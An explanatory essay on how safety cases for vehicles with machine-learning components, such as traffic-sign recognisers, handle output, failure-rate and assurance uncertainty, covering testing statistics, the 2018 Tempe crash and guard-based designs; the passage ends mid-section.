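# Communicating the uncertainty of machine-learning components in safety cases

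## Safety cases, integrity levels and three kinds of uncertainty

A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for machines that can injure people, and an independent expert (the assessor) reviews them before and during service. Some of these machines now contain machine-learning (ML) components, each made up of a model trained on data and the software directly around it. Nobody can list in advance all the mistakes such a component will make, so its makers have to decide whether to state its uncertainty in a form that experts and other software can inspect, or leave it inside the model and judge the component by its overall behaviour.

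One example is a traffic-sign recogniser, in which a camera behind the windscreen photographs the road, a trained model picks out the signs, and the car shows the driver the current speed limit. EU law requires cars, vans, buses and lorries to have such a system, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how to test it. The system may use cameras, map data and machine learning. On a test drive, normally 400 km long, it must find the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The requirement does not cover damaged signs, signs hidden by snow or leaves, or weather such as fog and heavy rain.

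### The parts of a safety case

The Commission asks for tests and documents rather than a safety case, but the same material could go into one. The top-level claim might be that the recogniser gives the correct limit often enough to be acceptably safe as an aid to drivers on public roads in the EU. The argument would break that claim into smaller ones: the recogniser reads signs with numbers, it handles signs without numbers (such as the end of a restriction), and it continues to do both after road authorities change their signs. The log of the 400 km drive is evidence. One assumption is that the roads on the test route resemble the roads customers drive on. If that is false, the log gives little support to the claim, even if the log is accurate.

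Engineers often draw such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims, called goals, are drawn as rectangles, with the overall claim at the top. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims states the strategy, which is the reasoning that connects them. Circles at the bottom refer to items of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and they may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Arrows with hollow heads lead to context or to assumptions, which are drawn as ovals marked with the letter A.

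The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the working group adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. But critics can use the diagram to find specific statements to challenge. For example, an assessor can find the oval containing the assumption about the test route and ask who compared that route with the roads customers use.

### Integrity levels

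The assessor should demand more evidence when a wrong output can do more harm. Industries express this as an integrity level, a grade for how dependable a safety function must be. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL), carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL). The general standard on integrity levels, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-3 (ISO, 2023), describes what any set of levels needs, above all requirements for achieving each level, but does not prescribe a particular set.

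According to ISO, one important use of integrity levels is in agreements between suppliers and buyers. A carmaker buying a recogniser can specify a level, and both sides then know what work it entails without negotiating over every test. Levels and safety cases are separate tools that engineers can combine. The earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2011) did not require a safety case, but it described how integrity levels could be used within part of one. The GSN working group gives an example diagram of an argument that assigns SIL 4 to a machine's primary protection system and SIL 2 to the secondary one. A reader of the diagram could reasonably ask whether those levels suit the hazards.

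An integrity level is assigned to a function, not to the model that performs it. Under the EU rules, the driver always remains responsible for obeying the speed limit, so the driver can disregard a wrong limit shown on the dashboard before it causes harm. The same model, with the same error rate, would need far stronger evidence if it set the speed of a driverless car.

### Why a learned model is hard to check

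Part of a speed-assistance system is ordinary software, and engineers know exactly what to check in it. In one permitted design, a car travelling at constant speed must give its sound or vibration warning after three seconds at 130% of the speed limit or more, four seconds at 120%, five at 110%, or six at any speed above the limit. An engineer can trace each of these numbers to a line of code and test on both sides of every threshold.

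No comparable list exists for the camera images. To write one, somebody would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a 50 sign, in every light and at every angle, and which only look like one. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a complete specification of this kind is infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of ML, and that training data takes its place. The usual software checks, such as those for division by zero, still apply to the platform that runs the model. They are poorly suited to finding an error caused by too few training pictures of wet signs at night, because a model with that error still runs as its programmers built it.

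What engineers can write down is something looser, which Burton calls a safety contract. Let i be an input, M(i) the output for that input, A a set of assumptions about the operating conditions and G a set of guarantees about the output. The contract is then:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

In words, whenever the conditions hold, the output is good enough. The EU rules fit this form fairly well. Their assumptions are an undamaged, uncovered sign and clear weather, and for numerical signs their guarantee is the right limit within two seconds of passing the sign. Since nobody can check every input, Burton requires only that inputs meeting the assumptions also meet the guarantees with some agreed minimum probability. This probability can't be determined in practice because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on real roads, so engineers use the failure rate they measure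 as a stand-in.

Existing safety standards set no failure probabilities for software because software does not wear out or fail at random, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains. Software, including a trained model, always gives the same output for the same input and state. The paper nevertheless defends a numerical target for ML components, arguing that faults very probably remain in them and that good techniques exist for estimating how often the outside world will trigger those faults.

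*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) starts from the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Conventional safety practice needs complete requirements, but because of this gap nobody can be sure of having them. It also needs tests that show whether the product meets those requirements, but for an ML component engineers must first choose measurable properties, such as robustness to sensor noise, and hope that achieving them makes the system safe. Finally, it needs the operating conditions to stay as described, but roads and signs change after a car has left the factory.

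Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, compare autonomous AI-based systems with conventional safety-critical ones and ask which gaps engineers would have to close to reach a comparable level of integrity. They recommend causal models of the environment and the system. For the recogniser, such a model might show how low sun on a wet sign causes glare, and how the glare causes a misreading. Engineers can then assess more rigorously whether their requirements are complete and consistent. This seems right, though a causal model contains only the causes its builders thought of. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain however good the models are, because the environment and the system are complex. They therefore want assurance to be repeated and self-critical, so that everyone can see how strong or weak the safety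 claims are.

### Output, failure-rate and assurance uncertainty

Discussions of "the uncertainty" of an ML component tend to conflate several kinds of doubt. Suppose the recogniser photographs a sign at dusk and returns 80. Output uncertainty is the probability that this particular answer is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), which also works with traffic signs, defines uncertainty this way and calls an estimate "dependable" only if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. Such an estimate might be "at most a 5% chance of error, with 99% confidence".

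Many models give each answer a score between 0 and 1, but the score is not necessarily a true probability. Burton's test is that about 80% of the detections a model scores at 0.8 should be correct. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Output uncertainty can also change within seconds, because a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes a recogniser that combines its predictions over successive images. This made the answers more accurate, and information from the image sequence also improved the uncertainty estimates.

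Failure-rate uncertainty is doubt about how often the component fails over its whole intended use. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs on German public roads. They want 99.99% confidence that the probability of it missing a stop sign, without any warning that it might be wrong, is below 0.002. In a hypothetical test on 100,000 images that all contain stop signs, a miss rate of 0.002 would give 200 misses. The true rate could easily be a little higher than the rate in one sample, so the recogniser has to miss fewer than 149 for them to have that confidence.

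That target covers only misses that occur "without any warning". A miss that the component flags as doubtful does not count as a safety violation, because the rest of the car can respond to the flag. Good estimates of output uncertainty can therefore lower the rate of dangerous failures even when the model makes as many mistakes as before.

Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. Burton and Herd include doubt about the evidence, the reasoning, whether the top claim was the right one to make, and whether the argument will still hold years from now. If the car crosses into France, for example, the arithmetic about 149 misses is no longer very informative, because the test images came from Germany. A redesign of German stop signs would raise the same problem.

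Kläs and colleagues quantify part of this doubt. They suppose that the recogniser operates outside its intended conditions with a probability of 0.0005, and assume the worst case, that it fails every time it does. The failure rate that testing must demonstrate then drops from 0.002 to about 0.0015. Engineers can seldom get a figure like 0.0005 from statistics alone, and Kläs and colleagues expect it to rest partly on expert judgement.

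Some assurance uncertainty can't be treated this way. Burton and Herd borrow a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Its lower levels cover randomness in the world and the width of a confidence interval, both of which can be expressed well in numbers. The higher levels cover doubts about whether the evidence is complete and, at the top of the four levels they use, whether anyone understands the process that produced it. People can offer only qualitative judgement about these doubts. The 99.99% in the stop-sign example addresses the width of an interval but not the uncertainty about France.

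In practice, failure-rate uncertainty and assurance uncertainty overlap. Burton and Herd count the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates as a form of assurance uncertainty, and a test on unrepresentative roads leaves both the rate and the argument in doubt. The two uncertainties are still worth distinguishing, because more test images of the same kind will narrow the interval around the rate but not make the roads more representative.

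### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians and ML researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in what is being predicted, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance that more data or a better model could reduce. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats prediction as inferring an outcome from observed features, and its simplest case is a coin toss, which has no features. A model cannot predict the next toss of a fair coin, however many tosses it was trained on. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives a clinical example. Experts may disagree about where the boundary between healthy and diseased tissue runs on an image, and a model can report that disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty.

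A sign half covered in snow might read 30 or 80, and if the visible pixels fit both, no amount of training will let the recogniser tell which. Its uncertainty about a clean, well-lit sign whose design was missing from the training data comes from ignorance, and more pictures would help. The Lamarr Institute notes that difficult problems usually involve both sources of uncertainty. Of the kinds of uncertainty described above, output uncertainty can come from either source, while assurance uncertainty comes largely from ignorance.

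### Who receives the information

Information about uncertainty can go to other software in the vehicle, which can slow the car; to the operator (here the driver), who can look at the road; or to the assessor, who can ask for more tests or withhold approval.

The EU rules already provide different information to the driver and the assessor. When the system has no speed limit to report, it must give the driver a dedicated signal. If it displays an assumed limit, it must show a question mark prominently next to the number. The Commission forbids manufacturers to use the failure warning light for this, so the driver can tell a broken system from one that is showing an assumed limit. The technical service, which assesses the system for approval, receives documents describing the basic design and the manufacturer's efforts to show that the system works in every member state, including an analysis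 of situations likely to be difficult.

From here on, explicit uncertainty means uncertainty in a form that people or other software can inspect and check. Internal uncertainty affects the model's computation but is not included in its output. Suppose the model scores the dusk sign at 0.55 for 80 and 0.40 for 60, picks the higher score and sends "80" to the display without the scores. An assessor can still judge such a recogniser from outside by counting how often it is right, and the 90% rule uses a count of this kind, measured over distance.

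A maker can make the uncertainty explicit to some recipients and hide it from others. The speed-control software might receive both scores and ignore any limit that scores below 0.7, while the driver sees only 80 and the assessor sees only the totals from the test drive. The uncertainty is then explicit only to the software. Another supplier might give the assessor a full calibration report on thousands of images but build a car whose model outputs only the chosen limit, 80. The assessor could check the scores thoroughly, but on a foggy night neither the driver nor the speed control would receive any indication that 60 had scored almost as high.

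## Leaving uncertainty inside the model and testing the whole

The model processes the camera image of the dusk sign that scored 0.55 for 80 and 0.40 for 60 in several stages before the driver sees a number. The image starts as a grid of brightness values. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a red ring or the curve of a digit. Engineers call these responses learned features because training produces them.

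The last layer turns the features into one raw score for each kind of sign. Suppose there are only three kinds, with raw scores of 3.0 for 80, 2.7 for 60 and 0.6 for 30. A standard function called softmax converts each raw score z into a share of the total:

score for sign k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

The results are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and only the label "80" goes on to the rest of the car.

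A clean sign in daylight might score 0.99 for 80, and the component would send the same "80" as it does for a less certain image. Later software can't distinguish the two images or recover the runner-up, 60, from the less certain one. The loss also affects how the car combines several images of one sign. Suppose two distant images each score 0.50 for 80 and 0.45 for 60, and a third, taken close up, scores 0.05 for 80 and 0.93 for 60. A vote on the labels gives 80 by two to one. Averaging the scores gives 0.35 for 80 and 0.61 for 60, and 60 is probably right because the close image is much the clearest.

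### The Tempe crash

A driving system can lose other information at the same point. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away. Within Uber's limits on automatic braking, it could have stopped in about 41 metres.

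The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. It classified the woman first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement across the road. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

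The planning software therefore never received the most useful information, which was that a single object had been crossing the road for several seconds and the classifier could not consistently identify it. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the same timeline, reports that about 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. It dropped that plan when the lidar (a laser distance sensor) showed a moving bicycle. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

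The evidence doesn't show that attaching a probability to each class would have saved the pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, which requires no probabilities. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had made many changes by then, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history. The repeated reclassification was a visible sign of uncertainty, and a simple rule could have slowed the car in response. A planner that received probabilities but still discarded the history might have done no better.

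The crash also had causes outside the software. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The case does not show that a single network would have performed better. It gives one reason to prefer separate components, because Uber's system had logged the classes and predicted paths, and investigators could trace the failed prediction to a specific rule about tracking history.

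### Passing on features instead of labels

An end-to-end model has no such handover between a classifier and a planner, because one network turns the sensor data into a driving plan. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a shift towards this design over the past decade, away from separate hand-built modules for perception, planning and control. The layers that set the speed would receive the dusk sign as a long list of features, some fitting 80 and others 60. If the drivers in the training data slowed down near signs that were hard to read, the model could learn to do the same. Nobody outside the model would see a score of 0.40 for 60, and the model might never compute one.

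Alex Kendall, the chief executive of the London company Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve's cars slow down in fog and edge forward at a blind turn until they have a clear view. A model that uses its uncertainty internally would behave this way, but so would one that had only copied how people drive in these conditions, and the two might act differently in situations absent from the training data.

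Keeping the uncertainty internal avoids a lossy interface and also seems to leave the maker with less to prove. For the speed control that ignores any limit scoring below 0.7, the maker must show that the scores are calibrated, that they stay calibrated in rain and at night, that 0.7 is a sensible threshold, and that the car behaves safely whenever it ignores a limit. A maker who reports no scores needs to show only that the car keeps to a safe speed often enough. Reporting no scores also prevents anyone from trusting one by mistake. A score of 0.97 on a sign half covered in snow looks like a measurement, and an engineer may rely on it without checking how it was produced.

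I̶n̶ practice the number of claims does not fall very far.

 

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Warwick and Wayve, sets out a template for end-to-end driving systems. It divides the work into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in service, and examines each under six headings, such as people, tools and measurements. This gives 90 sub-claims, which then need evidence. Most of them concern how the company works and would apply whether or not the model reported its uncertainty.

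A model without the interface may also rely on the wrong information. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) examined the internal representations of end-to-end driving models and found that learned correlations with no sound causal basis frequently affected their predictions. For instance, a model might slow down because the car in front has its brake lights on and never respond to the sign, yet still pass every test in which another car is ahead.

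### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, argues for building them from separate parts. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting, along with safety principles that engineers write down so the system does not have to learn them. The company presents these as a way to keep the system stable and interpretable. Elsewhere, Mobileye acknowledges that end-to-end learning can produce adaptive, human-like driving, but warns that its decisions can be hard to interpret, validate or modify.

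Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the parts of its model exchange learned features and that training signals can flow through the system end to end. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and a map of the road, which other software can use to check the system during driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in purely end-to-end systems and describes a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is a guard, which is assured separately and can override the model.

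A Waymo vice president told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems, but that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates at (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's blog post gives no results from those trials. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

Wayve argues the opposite. Kendall considers it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be strictly interpretable, meaning that someone could point to the one line of code that caused an action. He also thinks that hybrids of rules and learning often combine the disadvantages of both. Another Wayve executive told Shirouzu, reporting for Reuters in July 2026, that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. Tesla's head of AI gives a similar reason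 for abandoning modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that the modular system is much easier to debug, but that human values are very difficult to put into code.

The companies' designs are more alike than their arguments suggest. Shirouzu reports that Wayve's model produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Engineers could in principle inspect this intermediate output, but that has not yet satisfied Nissan, which plans to sell a van with Wayve's system. Nissan's technology chief calls the system the most advanced but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick professor and one of Chen's co-authors, would not call either approach safer.

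These outputs do not necessarily express uncertainty. Uber's system also produced a list of objects that people could inspect, but the list gave the planner no measure of how uncertain each classification was. Researchers can examine a network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity using only a few active features at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applied one to a driving planner. The features fell into interpretable clusters that matched the intended route and the car's motion, and they responded systematically when the researchers altered the scene. An assessor could learn from this what the planner responds to, but not how often it is wrong.

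### Counting failure-free tests

For that, the assessor needs tests of the whole system. The arithmetic is simplest when the system completes all of them without a failure. Let p be the highest acceptable probability of failure in one trial. If the true probability were exactly p, a single trial would succeed with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials would all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A worse system would have a smaller chance still. The tester chooses a small number α, such as 0.05, and runs enough trials that an unacceptable system has at most that chance of passing them all:

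(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms reverses the inequality when both sides are divided by ln(1 − p), which is negative. The smallest sufficient number of trials is therefore:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs roughly 3/p trials for 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the figure for 99% confidence as 4.6/p. The stop-sign target described earlier, a miss rate below 0.002 with 99.99% confidence, would take 4,601 signs in a row without an unflagged miss.

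The same test results can support many claims. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the example of 4,602 demands without a failure, which support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.001 with 99% confidence, below 0.0005 with 90% confidence, or below 0.00015 with 50% confidence. A maker who quotes only the pfd can make it as low as they like by accepting less confidence, so an assessor needs both the pfd and the confidence level.

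For driving, distance replaces the number of trials. If collisions occur at random at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in d kilometres is e^(−λd), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ kilometres without a collision. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 3.85 million km. The required distance is then about 11.6 million km, which would take a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 km a day, more than a year.

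Systems that meet the safety target often fail this test. A car that collides once per 7.7 million km is twice as safe as the target requires, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing the distance without a collision. The maker can plan a test that permits one collision, but the required distance then rises to about 18.3 million km.

### When the count is valid

The formula assumes that the tests resemble future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical in both, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. That combination never appears in the operating records, but if a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail there despite its excellent record.

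A car's test driving can never match its customers' driving exactly, and small differences can matter a great deal. If 1% of customers' driving is in snow, none of the test driving was, and the car collides 100 times as often in snow, its overall collision rate will be about twice the rate measured in the tests. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates a classifier's failure rate using an explicit model of how often each kind of input will occur in use, known as an operational profile. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announces a related method, developed with Wayve, for testing driving datasets against the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Either method can reveal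 that snow is missing from the data, but only if the operational profile or ODD includes snow.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester shows the recogniser 1,500 images of only 50 signs, glare or dirt that spoils one image of a sign is likely to spoil the others of that sign. The results are then little stronger as evidence than 50 trials, which would support a failure probability of about 0.06 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.002 for 1,500 independent trials. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, raises a similar objection to counting hours of operation. The usual mathematics applies only if the chance of failure in the next moment stays the same however long the software has been running. This isn't true of an operating system, because its internal state builds up between start-up and shutdown. Ladkin suggests treating each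 complete run as one trial, which leaves far fewer trials than hours.

Testers must also notice every failure. For the recogniser, this requires correct labels on the test images. If the labeller misreads a dirty sign as 80 and the model does too, the test records a success. If checkers overlook half of all failures at random, the tester needs twice as many apparently failure-free trials.

Littlewood shows that testing a system without seeing a failure can reduce confidence in it. In one of his examples, an assessor is at first 99.6% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001. After more than 17,000 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%. The assessor already had some doubt about the method used to recognise failures, and so many tests without one could mean that the method was defective. The result depends on the beliefs Littlewood gave the assessor,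 and he was unsure how often it would arise in practice.

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough, and that assessors usually also need to know about the software's internal design. This is a serious problem for a maker whose safety case depends on judging the model only from outside. In an example from the same paper, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer. No amount of ordinary operation with a good signal would have revealed the dependency.

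### What an update does to the evidence

The formula also assumes that the probability of failure stays constant, so in principle the count starts again whenever the maker changes the model. Kendall says that Wayve revises its large models "month on month". Repeating the 11.55 million km test every month would take almost 1,300 cars, each driving 300 km a day. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, nearly 28 times the distance in the example, but it retrained its models along the way, so the version now on the road drove only some of those miles.

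Makers rightly keep the earlier evidence. According to Chen and colleagues, a change to a car in service should lead to an assessment of its likely effects, regression tests, renewed verification and validation, and an update to the safety case. A regression test runs the new version on situations that the old one handled, and it can show that the update has broken something that used to work. It provides little evidence about situations that neither version has encountered. Ladkin and Littlewood also cite work by Peter Bishop that derives an upper limit on the expected number of accidents when developers correct faults as they find them, so some statistical argument is possible even for a changing system.

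How much test evidence still applies after a change depends partly on the design. If a maker replaces only the sign recogniser in a modular car, the brake test results still apply. Retraining an end-to-end network can change any part of its behaviour, so engineers have no obvious way to tell which old results still apply. Makers of modular cars have a smaller version of this problem, because a new recogniser makes different mistakes from the old one, and the speed control has never been tested with those mistakes.

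## Guarding a model whose uncertainty is not trusted

Retraining a model puts much of its test evidence in doubt. A maker can limit this problem by basing the safety claim on a guard, a separate part of the system that engineers understand and that stays the same when the model changes. The layer that checks Waymo's planned paths is one example. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) makes a detailed case for building systems this way.

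### The dependability perspective

Bloomfield and Rushby start from how rare failures must be. An airliner must not suffer a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours. American roads have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. That would put cars in the same range as airliners, or beyond it. Testing alone can't support such figures, since a single system would need around 115,000 years to complete a billion hours of testing.

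Regulators still certify airliners because engineers don't rely on test results alone. They also know what each critical part does, how it works and how its failure could cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby roughly estimate how much this knowledge helps. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. If analysis of the design has made an assessor 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more. Ten thousand hours of testing could then support a prediction for 100,000 hours of service, perhaps a small fleet's first year, and that year's experience would support a prediction for the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises this kind of gradual release when it rests on tests alone, but accepts it when the initial confidence is justified.

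That initial confidence isn't possible with a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights, and nobody can inspect them to determine how the network will respond to a wet sign at night. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

They conclude that designers should expect the model to fail and arrange for something simpler to catch the failure. They call this the dependability perspective. In its pure form, it gives the model no credit in the safety case, whereas what they call the "trustworthiness" perspective gives it credit for careful training and testing. Most real designs would fall somewhere between the two. The dependability approach is older than machine learning. Engineers have long used it for bought-in software whose origins they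 could not check.

In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby restate the idea as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", a distinction they credit to Winther and Fredriksen. For the sign recogniser, safe AI would mean showing that the model reads signs correctly. Safe use of AI would mean showing that the car keeps to a safe speed even when the model misreads a sign. They observe that developers rely more on safe AI as AI makes up more of the system, and argue that developers should do the opposite.

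### What a guard receives, checks and does

In the simplest example, a learned model flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. The guard receives the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system and, if the aircraft crosses the boundary, takes over through a conventional guidance system. The guard doesn't need to assess the model's manoeuvres. It also checks only the situations that arise, whereas a proof about the model would have to cover every possible situation.

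The London consultancy Adelard developed a more general design in a set of safety case templates for Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. In the templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) surround an ML sensor with guards that monitor different things:

| Guard | What it receives | What it might check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Readings of the operating conditions | Whether there is enough light for a drone's camera |
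| Health | Signs of strain in the model | Whether small changes to the image change the answer |
| Behaviour | The model's inputs and outputs | Whether the speed exceeds a maximum for the weather |

When a guard detects a problem, a recovery function responds by briefly overriding the steering, reducing speed, stopping the vehicle in a safe state or abandoning the journey. A guard whose threshold for intervening is too low makes the model less useful and can create new hazards, such as sudden braking in traffic.

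The design works only if engineers can describe a region of operation that is safe, useful and easier to check than the model itself, which they can't do for many outputs. A guard that rejects any speed limit above 130 km/h would catch an absurd answer, but not a 60 sign read as 80. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny change in a model's input can sharply change its output, and that a guard may miss this if every output stays within the permitted range.

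The guards in the templates' worked example do not use ML. Learned guards would be more complex, engineers might be unable to verify them, and some traditional methods of building confidence would no longer apply. Avoiding ML is sensible here because the safety case needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, but the templates do not require it.

### What the model's own score is worth

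A guard of this kind responds in the same way whether the recogniser scored its answer at 0.55 or 0.99. On the pure dependability view, reporting the score makes no difference to the safety case, because the case does not rely on it. The maker has to show that the guard detects every relevant hazard and responds in time, but does not have to show that the scores are calibrated.

A model's confidence score is hard to trust because the same training data and weights produce both the answer and the score, so a gap in the data can make the model wrong and confident at once. Bloomfield and colleagues judge that a confidence value computed as part of the prediction would probably not be diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own. Some learned confidence values also aren't probabilities, so engineers must find a safe threshold for them by testing, and do so again whenever the model changes.

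The templates allow the model's own confidence scores a supporting role, such as helping to detect conditions unlike the training data, provided that other guards are present. The scores can also be useful without counting as safety evidence. For example, if the car slows down whenever the score is low, the guard may have to intervene less often. But a supervisor that relies on these scores gives weaker protection than a guard with separate information, because it cannot catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

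### A guard also needs a picture of the road

The aircraft's guard needs only a position, but a car's guard needs to know where the road, the other vehicles and the pedestrians are, which is hard to extract from camera images without ML. Engineers can write conventional software that checks a planned path for collisions, and can verify it thoroughly, but the software relies on the perception system to locate obstacles. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the software can approve a path that would hit them. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for avoiding unsafe situations, because it relies on the same perception of the surroundings as the main driving system.

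*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with a guard that needs very little perception. One such guard is automatic emergency braking, which can work with a simple sensor such as radar and control laws based on how vehicles move. Engineers can assure it strongly within a narrow set of conditions, or "micro-ODD", such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

Emergency braking is a crude guard because it can respond to a false alarm, brake harder than necessary or cause the car behind to hit the braking car. It also leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

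They therefore put a safety layer between the main driving system and the emergency brake. This layer uses ML to build its own, simpler picture. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. The safety layer, which registers only an unidentified obstruction, could have changed lanes well before that. Nobody can assure this layer strongly, but the safety case relies on it only to make emergency braking rarer, not to keep the car safe. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system intervenes early so that the shutdown system seldom has to.

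A car could also carry several emergency guards, each for a different micro-ODD, and a selector to switch between them. The selector would probably need ML, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect its task to be simple enough to be adequately assured from the trustworthiness perspective.

In the longer term, they want to assure the main picture itself, and suggest using predictive processing to do so. Perception systems usually work from images to objects. The car would instead use its current picture to predict what its sensors will register next, and correct the picture when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle it was tracking suddenly disappeared, the large prediction error would trigger slower, more careful processing. That processing might suggest that an undetected white truck was blocking the view, and the car could change lanes as a precaution.

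These proposals largely solve the problem for an aircraft in fenced airspace or a shuttle on its own track. They help on a highway, where automatic braking for obstacles ahead covers one important hazard. On city streets, they provide strong assurance only against hazards that simple sensors can detect. Protection against the rest comes from layers that Bloomfield and Rushby consider weakly assured at best, and predictive processing for cars is still a research aim.

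Predictive processing would also bring explicit uncertainty back into the design, as a prediction error that other software can use. Because this error comes from comparing a prediction with later sensor data, it doesn't depend on the network's own score. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that if the sensor data doesn't show whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system could keep both possibilities open and choose an action that is safe for either. Uber's software kept only one class at a time.

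### Several sensors and shared causes of failure

Makers can also reduce missed detections by combining sensors that fail in different ways. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters.

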